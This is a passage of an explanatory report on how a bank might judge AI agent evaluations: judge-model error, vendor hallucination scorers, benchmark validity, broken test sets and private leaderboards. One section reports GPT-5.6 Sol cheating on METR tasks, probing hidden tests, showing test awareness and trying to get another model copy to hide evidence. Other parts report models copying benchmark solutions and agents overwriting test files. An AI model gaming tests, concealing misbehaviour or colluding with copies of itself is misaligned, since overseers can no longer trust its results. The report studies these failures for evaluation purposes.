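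The bank could also ignore the judge and compare the staff's own marks on those 400 outputs, which would narrow the margin on the gap between the agents to about 8.8 points. The corrected judge scores have a slightly narrower margin than human labels alone for A (5.8 points against 6.1) but a wider one for B (9.1 against 6.4). To bring the margin on the gap down to four points, the bank would need almost 1,000 labels per agent without the judge and about 1,500 with the correction. Lee and colleagues say their method beats human labels only for some combinations of true score, sensitivity and specificity.

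In the paper's own example, about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below ten points when the observed pass rate is 30%, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. The example is unusually favorable because the corrected pass rate is exactly zero and the interval can't go below zero. The paper's advice on which outputs to label is more useful. It suggests starting with about ten good and ten bad outputs, estimating both error rates, and then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

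The correction also breaks down when the judge is poor. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the correction assumes a judge better than random guessing, one that passes good outputs more often than bad ones. A judge that barely meets this condition is still nearly useless. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

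A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all tasks − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The statistician chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is bad, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human pass rate, which makes this method the safer choice for B. But Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the tasks in the test, so the bank should draw its sample at random from those tasks.

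All of this treats the human label as correct, but people also disagree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three annotators marked each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. If the bank's staff can't agree on whether "one refund a year" means a calendar year, a statistical correction can't settle the question.

### Tests of general judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made judge models a standard method and listed their main faults. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The judge usually sees two answers and picks the better one. According to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the data, 58 expert annotators marked the answers, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs more than 80% of the time.

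To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders. All three changed their verdicts with the order, and most favoured whichever answer came first. They also tested for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, by padding 23 numbered lists with repetition. They couldn't determine whether judges favour their own answers, because they had too little data and the differences were small. *InspectorRAGet* found that GPT-4 seemed to prefer answers from its own model. It also found that human annotators chose longer answers more often, so a judge that learned from people may have picked up this preference from them.

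Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They ran 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026, on three sets of labelled comparisons and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, and JudgeBench supplied 350 items with objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. It originally listed the better answer first every time, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%, and Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

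Their main finding is that raw agreement overstates how well judges match people. On MT-Bench, the best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Chance explains only part of that gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if people preferred each of two answers equally often. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges that handle ties badly. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points.

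The rankings of the judges changed with the test. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all three sets. Results differed even more between studies. *Judge's Verdict*, which tested 54 judges, found that Mixtral 8x22B agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.813. Norman and colleagues placed a model of the same name last on JudgeBench, with a score of 0.27. The studies used different tasks, so both could be right, but a bank that picked its judge from one ranking could have found it near the bottom of the other.

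Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with a reliability above 0.95. Yet Qwen picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would pick it 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was about two-thirds as large, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Position bias matters when the bank compares two agents' answers side by side, but it doesn't arise when the judge marks one reply at a time.

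Recent studies differ on whether the length of an answer affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the two in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. The expanded pairs are probably a better test of length bias, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also be better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that mark answers about images as well as text, found that padding affected their verdicts even more than the order of the answers did.

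The same study found that judges tended to score their own answers higher. A bank comparing Claude with GPT should therefore avoid using either as the only judge, or at least check the judge's specificity on each model's answers.

The usual fix for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders, but this can make its scoring worse. In *Judging the Judges*, it improved one Gemini judge by 4.7 points on MT-Bench. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, it made three judges significantly worse, and GPT-4o lost 11.1 points. The bank should measure the judge again after any such fix.

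A judge can also agree well with people overall but poorly on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges' ratings with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. The overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Across seven criteria, such as whether the chatbot validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The bank's judge could similarly detect rudeness reliably but miss most wrong refund dates.

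Where no human labels exist, some testers compare judges with each other. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judges from different companies mark the same 200 samples. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles more than two raters. The usual minimum is 0.67. Agreement on the Factual Correctness metric was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries, while agreement on Noise Sensitivity was only 0.42. So for some metrics, the result can depend on the choice of judge. Even high agreement would not prove the scores correct, since the judges may share the same mistakes.

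Language-model judges can do well on tasks where people have checked them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappa between 0.59 and 0.88 in the ten studies that reported it, with a median of 0.78. Researchers may be less inclined to publish results for a judge that failed, so the typical untested judge is probably worse.

### What Patronus and Galileo published about their own scorers

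Patronus AI tested Lynx on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 answers that its own researchers assembled from six existing datasets. Four of those datasets contained only answers that the documents supported, so the researchers had GPT-4o change correct answers slightly to contradict the documents and labelled the results as hallucinations. People checked 200 of these examples and agreed with 94% of the labels.

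Lynx's larger version scored 87.4% on average and GPT-4o 86.5%. Ravi and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that Lynx had the highest accuracy on every task.

| Dataset | Among Lynx's training sources? | Lynx (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Yes | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| CovidQA (research on Covid-19) | Yes | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Yes | 86.4% | 84.3% |
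| RAGTruth (answers by various models) | Yes | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| HaluEval (general questions) | No | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | Accounts differ | 81.4% | 85.3% |

Lynx's lead comes mainly from datasets that also supplied its training examples. The training and test examples were separate, but GPT-4o had generated the errors in both sets in the same way. Lynx was half a point ahead on HaluEval and four points behind on FinanceBench. Its overall lead of 0.9 points is also much smaller than the 6% disagreement over the labels.

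RAGTruth is the most informative row because its errors came from models answering naturally and people had labelled them. Of the 900 test answers, 740 were sound, so a scorer that passed everything would have been right 82.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Lynx. When the researchers added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data, Lynx's score rose to 85.8%, while results on most of its other training sources fell slightly. A trained scorer does best on data like its training data, so a bank would want to know whether that data included anything like its own conversations.

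Galileo's validation of Luna has a different weakness, which is that the main test measures how well Luna reproduces GPT-4-turbo's labels. Belyi and colleagues took questions and documents from datasets in five fields, including customer support and finance, and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku write new answers. GPT-4-turbo then labeled which sentences in the answers the documents supported, and those labels were used for both training and the main test. GPT-4-turbo therefore gets a perfect score in the results table.

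The test used AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Luna reached 0.80, and the best competitor, which combined several GPT-3.5 verdicts, reached 0.74. When the researchers trained a version without any customer support, finance or legal data, its score fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 on customer support, but from 0.82 to 0.64 on finance. They attributed the finance drop to financial tables, which that version had never seen.

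Galileo also tested Luna on RAGTruth, a dataset that outsiders built and labelled. Across all tasks, Luna caught 86.1% of the unsupported answers, but only 52.7% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. On question answering, the task closest to the bank's use, it caught 80%, and 37.8% of its flags were correct. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best overall result.

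When real errors are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If 18% of the question-answering examples were unsupported, as in the RAGTruth answers that Patronus used, Luna's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of sound answers. If 2% of the bank's 100,000 conversations contained an unsupported claim, Luna would flag around 29,500 conversations at the same error rates. Only 1,600 of those flags would be correct, and staff would soon stop reading them.

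### Outside tests of the same products

Sardana tested Lynx, HHEM, a plain judge and two other methods on six datasets. According to Sardana, Lynx had been trained on the sources of four of them, including FinanceBench, so only the other two tested it on unfamiliar sources. On FinQA, which contains difficult questions about financial reports, a plain judge using the small general model GPT-4o-mini was among the best two methods, ahead of Lynx. On ELI5, which asks for simplified explanations, no method did very well, and Lynx again finished outside the top two. The test was somewhat harsh on Lynx, because Sardana counted any incorrect answer as a failure, whereas Lynx checks only whether the documents support the answer.

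Sardana isn't neutral either, since the study's code is in a repository that belongs to Cleanlab, and Cleanlab's own product was among the best two methods on all six datasets. Sardana also dropped HaluEval and RAGTruth, the remaining parts of HaluBench, after finding frequent labelling errors in them. HaluEval supplies about two-thirds of HaluBench's examples. If Sardana is right, Patronus's headline figure rests partly on faulty labels, but Cleanlab competes with Patronus, which is a reason to want an independent check.

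*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), which presents another rival detector, reports better results for Lynx. The 8-billion-parameter version beat HHEM and the MiniCheck family of scorers on average across the test sets, but most of those sets were again sources of Lynx's training data. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, a MiniCheck model a tenth of Lynx's size did better. Ravi and colleagues had said they built Lynx for question answering and left summaries for later.

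MiniCheck's accuracy also varies by dataset. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper about Vectara's leaderboard, measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A scorer that passes everything gets 50% on this measure. When scoring whole answers, the largest MiniCheck model got between 78% and 80% on three datasets and 55.7% on the fourth.

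The most practical outside test of Lynx comes from *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The paper used the 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx to check 2,989 answers. Lynx caught nearly every hallucination, but between 43% and 64% of its flags were false alarms, depending on the version of the question-answering system. Many of the wrongly flagged answers were incomplete or were refusals. The paper therefore used a larger model, GPT-5, to recheck every flagged answer and separate the real hallucinations from the false alarms.

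The team had first considered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the detector, but it failed checks they had set in advance because it too counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Norman and colleagues ranked the same model third of 21 on RewardBench. Counting refusals as hallucinations is a particular problem for the bank, because its agent should decline a second refund. Before using either model, the bank would need to check how many correct refusals the model marks as failures.

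Outside tests of Luna are hard to find, and Sardana's comparison didn't include it, so the bank would have to rely on Galileo's figures or run its own check. Patronus AI's documentation page *Lynx* lists both the model and the evaluation platform as retired, though the research paper remains public. A customer that had measured Lynx's errors on its own conversations would have to measure the replacement's errors too, but it could reuse the human labels.

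## Whether a test measures the property it names

Suppose the bank has checked that its judge model almost always agrees with staff labels, and its agent then passes 92% of 200 refund tasks. The bank can trust those grades, but its invented customers may still make clearer requests than real ones, so the pass rate may overstate how well the agent handles real refunds.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The 92% is good evidence that the agent applies the refund rule to plain requests, but weak evidence that it is ready to launch. Researchers often call this "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, where examiners needed to measure things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

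*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the accuracy of a test's scorer from whether the test measures the ability it names. A test has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent completed the task, so a bad judge model reduces outcome validity. A test has task validity if agents with the ability in question can complete the task and agents without it can't.

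### Four kinds of evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists seven forms of validity. For a buyer, most of them concern coverage, agreement with other measures, prediction and transfer.

Coverage, or content validity, means that the tasks include all the important parts of the property. Some mathematics tests for models reuse questions from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions wouldn't predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with. The bank's task set has a similar gap if it leaves out customers whom the bank charged twice.

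A test of bias should rank models in roughly the same order as other tests of bias, and its ranking should differ more from those of tests of other properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, asks about ambiguous social situations. For example, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

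BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did. Its average correlation with those tests was 0.15 higher than with the other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ is often the only bias test developers report when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues found that sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a judge model) predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. When they divided the tests only into judge-scored and all others, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. So if a vendor shows that its safety score agrees with another vendor's, the buyer should ask whether a judge model produced both.

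Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, because "bias" may cover several separate faults, and good tests of different faults needn't agree. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which raises a strong model's score on nearly every test and may explain why tests of reasoning and knowledge were so hard to tell apart. The method can also produce evidence in a test's favor. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their makers intended.

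Prediction means that the score forecasts later results. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was for years a standard test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues report that scores drop significantly when testers write new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in the models' training data. The bank can check prediction itself by having staff review 300 random refund conversations after launch. If the agent handled 80% correctly, the test score was 12 points too high. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points.

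Transfer, or ecological validity, is the extent to which test results carry over to the setting where a system will be used. An agent can buy the right shoes on a mock shopping site without ever having to handle an item that sells out halfway through the order. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) warns that a model with strong leaderboard results may still fail inside a company's own system.

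### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to test how well models write software. Its tasks come from the recorded history of real projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a new feature, and writes the feature. Hidden tests check that the feature works and that nothing else broke. The public part has 731 tasks, and the share that frontier models pass rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

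In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers. In July it withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it reached that figure. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731 public tasks. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%.

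OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some hidden tests require details that the description doesn't mention, so they reject working code. Some descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and others contradict the tests. Some tests check too little and pass incomplete features.

The true share may be higher than 30%, because nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely. It may also be lower, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Including a few dozen unflagged tasks in their review would have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

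Both companies have something at stake. Scale sells tests and training data to developers, and a widely used public benchmark helps it advertise its skill. OpenAI competes on the benchmark it was judging. A developer whose models fail a fifth of the tasks benefits if people blame the tasks, and one whose rival is ahead benefits if people ignore the ranking. OpenAI also used its own coding product, Codex, for the agent review and concluded that agents are increasingly useful for such checks. However, OpenAI had to retract its advice from five months earlier, and it reported the fourth type of fault, which makes models look better than they are.

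OpenAI's own numbers also suggest that the faults don't only lower scores. The best model's 80.3% pass rate is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks are sound, the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with some other main fault. On those, the model guessed an unstated requirement, worked it out from the surrounding code, or had access to the answer.

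Other companies also found evidence that models look up solutions. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, found in an audit that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix for 63% of the tasks it solved, according to a blog post by the vendor Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up answers to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking.

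None of this confirms OpenAI's count of broken tasks. The public tasks are open to anyone, so Scale or an outsider could check which faults in the disputed ones are real. A one-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is about seven tasks, and at least 200 are in doubt. The audit didn't cover the 858 held-out and 276 private tasks that the software vendor Verdent counts in the full benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

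OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. It later recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's second review, which covered the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or description.

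In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests would be most common. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other 362. The method was also unlikely to find tests that are too easy. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems with incorrect code.

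OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. A contaminated test partly measures memory, even if it is scored accurately. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used a second model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

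Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found even more errors in its own test, FrontierMath, which contains unpublished mathematics problems that usually take a specialist hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had completed the full review, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350.

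| Test | Who built it | Who audited it | Problems examined closely | Problems found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an older test | OpenAI | 138 of 500, all ones that o3 often failed | 82 (at least 16.4% of the test) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Scale AI | OpenAI | 286 of 731, chosen by a filter | 200 to 249 (27.4% to 34.1%) |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI | Epoch AI | Full review of the set | 147 of 350 (42%) |

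Epoch's figure is the highest of the three, but that doesn't make FrontierMath the worst test, because Epoch reviewed the whole set, repaired it and published a log of the changes. The corrections raised models' scores but left their order broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. The old scores were therefore fairly good evidence of which model was better, but not of how much mathematics a model could do.

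Most of these faults concern whether a pass or fail is deserved. Fixing them would leave open whether the benchmark measures skill at software work in general, because adding features to existing projects is only one part of that work. Even if SWE-bench Pro scored every answer correctly, it wouldn't show whether a model can find out what a confused client wants.

### When the model cheats

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code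 that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

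Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an eight-hour task. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for cheating can change it a lot.

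Each way of scoring cheating suits a different question. A company that wants work done by the rules should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless to it. That method is less suitable for estimating the most a model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, that assumption overstates their ability. For Sol, leaving those attempts out also removed all the data on several of the long tasks from which METR learns most.

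Counting cheating as success gives the least believable figure, a time horizon of 270 hours. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so that figure is extrapolated far beyond the longest task.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different rate from the same model. The bank should ask its vendor how many runs involved cheating, how the vendor looked for it, and what the pass rate is with those runs counted as failures.

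### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test predicts little about a system that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. METR reports that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This is a warning sign, but METR doesn't say how often it happened or whether Sol behaved better or worse as a result.

Sol's faults, such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were fairly obvious. OpenAI had told METR about incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR took some comfort from how visible the faults were, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR says it could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether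 a model has done so, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The bank's agent may respond to clues that it is being tested, even if it probably isn't trying to deceive anyone. These clues could include a customer called Test User 14, a balance of exactly £1,000 or a tool named `mock_refund`. The bank can check by running the same tasks with realistic names, amounts and tool labels. If the pass rate changes, the clues were affecting the score.

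### How often test makers check validity

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Researchers merely had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better for this to count as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from easily available data.

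Definitions were also a weak point. Although 78.2% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, almost half of those definitions were of something contested, such as harmlessness.

Two reviewers read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on average, corrected for chance), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review, a common practice in the commercial market.

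Zhu and colleagues examined fewer tests but actively looked for flaws in them. They wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Their most useful method for the bank was to run an agent that does nothing.

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. Some of the airline's customers want changes that the rules forbid, and the agent should decline and leave the booking alone. The scorer checked only that the booking was unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while a real agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The bank would make the same mistake if its test of the second refund checked only that no money moved. If 40 of its 200 tasks call for a refusal, a silent agent would score 20%. Running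 such an agent takes a few minutes, and any score above zero points to tasks that need a better check.

In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it never varied the shape of the test data. OSWorld understated performance because its tasks used live websites. After those sites changed their layouts, 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section no longer worked, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low on that section.

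Zhu and colleagues could find the faults because all ten benchmarks were open to inspection. A vendor's private tests may be better or worse, but customers can't check them for similar faults without seeing the tasks.

### Singapore's pilot with commercial testers

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to an IMDA press release, the pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI. The rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required an outside tester, an application that was live or about to be, and tests of the whole application, not just the model inside it.

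The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most built test data for their particular use, and many added simulated conversations or deliberate attacks. They relied mainly on human reviewers and judge models for scoring. According to AI Verify Foundation, knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results was harder than running the tests and computing the numbers. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that human experts were essential at every stage.

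This supports the case against general leaderboards, because the deployers and testers had real applications to test and mostly decided that ready-made tests wouldn't help. It is weaker evidence about the tests they wrote instead, because the pilot aimed to collect good practice, not to measure whether the new tests predicted failures after launch. The applications were also fairly protected. According to the pilot's brochure (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), only five of the 17 served customers or the public, and 12 had a person checking the work. A bank agent that issues refunds to the public without human review needs stronger evidence than most of them did.

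The testers themselves saw a problem with consistency. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Testing firms would benefit commercially from recognised standards, but by asking for them, participants also admitted that a buyer can't yet assume two vendors would agree. Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent programme, described in the OECD's entry for the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

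### What a buyer should ask for

The table lists evidence the bank could request from a vendor and the share of the 445 academic benchmarks whose papers offered something comparable.

| Evidence | For the refund agent | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the property | Which refund rules and customers the test covers, and which it leaves out | 78.2% |
| Comparison with similar tests | Whether another test of rule-following ranks the same agents in the same order | 35.2% |
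| A human score on the same tasks | How often the bank's complaints staff pass | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | Results on replayed conversations with real customers | 31.2% |
| Margins of error or statistical tests | Whether a three-point lead could be luck | 16.0% |

The human score is especially useful for finding broken tasks. If experienced staff pass only 70% of the refund tasks, either the rules are unclear or the answer key is wrong, and the bank should fix that before blaming the agent.

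The bank should also ask for the score of an agent that does nothing, the number of faulty tasks the vendor has found, and a log of corrections. A vendor that has never found a faulty task probably hasn't looked for one. Good disclosure can be short. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which describes a test of AI agents on research problems, answers Zhu and colleagues' checklist in two paragraphs. It explains how the test keeps agents away from the answers and how its makers check for cheating, and it identifies the main gap, which is that no human researchers have attempted the tasks.

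Commercial vendors' public pages seldom show whether a good score means a good agent. Even the figures that Patronus AI and Galileo published cover only scorer accuracy. Vendors may give paying customers more evidence, so it is worth asking before signing.

Buyers also have to decide what score is good enough and how much testing to do. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* offers guidance on both questions and acknowledges that there are too few benchmarks for specific uses. No vendor can show by itself whether its test scores predict results in use, because it never learns which refunds the bank later had to reverse. The bank would have to report those cases to the vendor and ask how the test had scored similar requests.

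## Private test sets and commercial leaderboards

OpenAI could count the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of the benchmark's tasks. Outsiders can't check the 1,134 tasks that Scale withholds, so they can't tell whether those are any better. But some models copied the solutions to the published tasks. Any vendor that ranks models has to accept either some copying or some limits on outside checking.

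### Public, private and shared test sets

Vendors withhold tasks mainly because developers may train on them. A developer can do this without meaning to, because training data includes vast numbers of web pages, some of which contain the tasks. If a model can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a public set, it will score 68% on that set (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%). The score alone won't show that eight of those points come from memorisation.

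A private set prevents most of this, but outsiders cannot see its faulty tasks. Some sets fall in between because the vendor shares them with some developers and not others.

| Test set | Who has the answers | Who can look for errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone | The 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro |
| Shared with some | The vendor and chosen developers | The vendor and those developers | FrontierMath |
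| Private | The vendor | The vendor and any reviewer it admits | Scale's SEAL leaderboards |

Testing most leading models with a private set exposes its prompts to the models' developers, because the models run on the developers' own computers. A developer may keep a copy of the prompts and, although it doesn't get the answers, could pay experts to write them. Vendors can avoid this only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

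The bank's refund tasks are also a private test set. The company that built the underlying model has little reason to train on them, but the software firm that sells the bank its support agent has plenty of reason to, so the bank should withhold some tasks from that firm.

A vendor can also reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing a random sample of its private tasks. If outsiders examine 100 of 1,000 tasks and find ten faulty, the faulty share of the whole set is probably between 4% and 16%. The vendor then has to replace the 100 published tasks.

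### SEAL

Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) ranks models on private tasks. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (Scale AI, 2024) describes the method used at the launch in May 2024, when the rankings covered coding, instruction following, mathematics and multilingual ability. Experts write the prompts from scratch. Scale interviews the raters and tests them on tasks with known answers, and staff review both prompts and ratings in several rounds.

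In coding, Scale compared each model with every other model at least 50 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024). With only 50 comparisons, a model that wins 30 has a win rate of 60%, give or take about 14 points, so it may be no better than its opponent. Scale sensibly gave three models joint first place in coding, although their scores ranged from 1112 to 1155.

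The mathematics ranking was closer still. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.19 and GPT-4 Turbo 95.10, and SiliconANGLE called the result an undisputed win for Claude. On a test of 1,000 questions, that lead would be about one question. A single error in the answer key could change the order, and nobody outside Scale could detect it.

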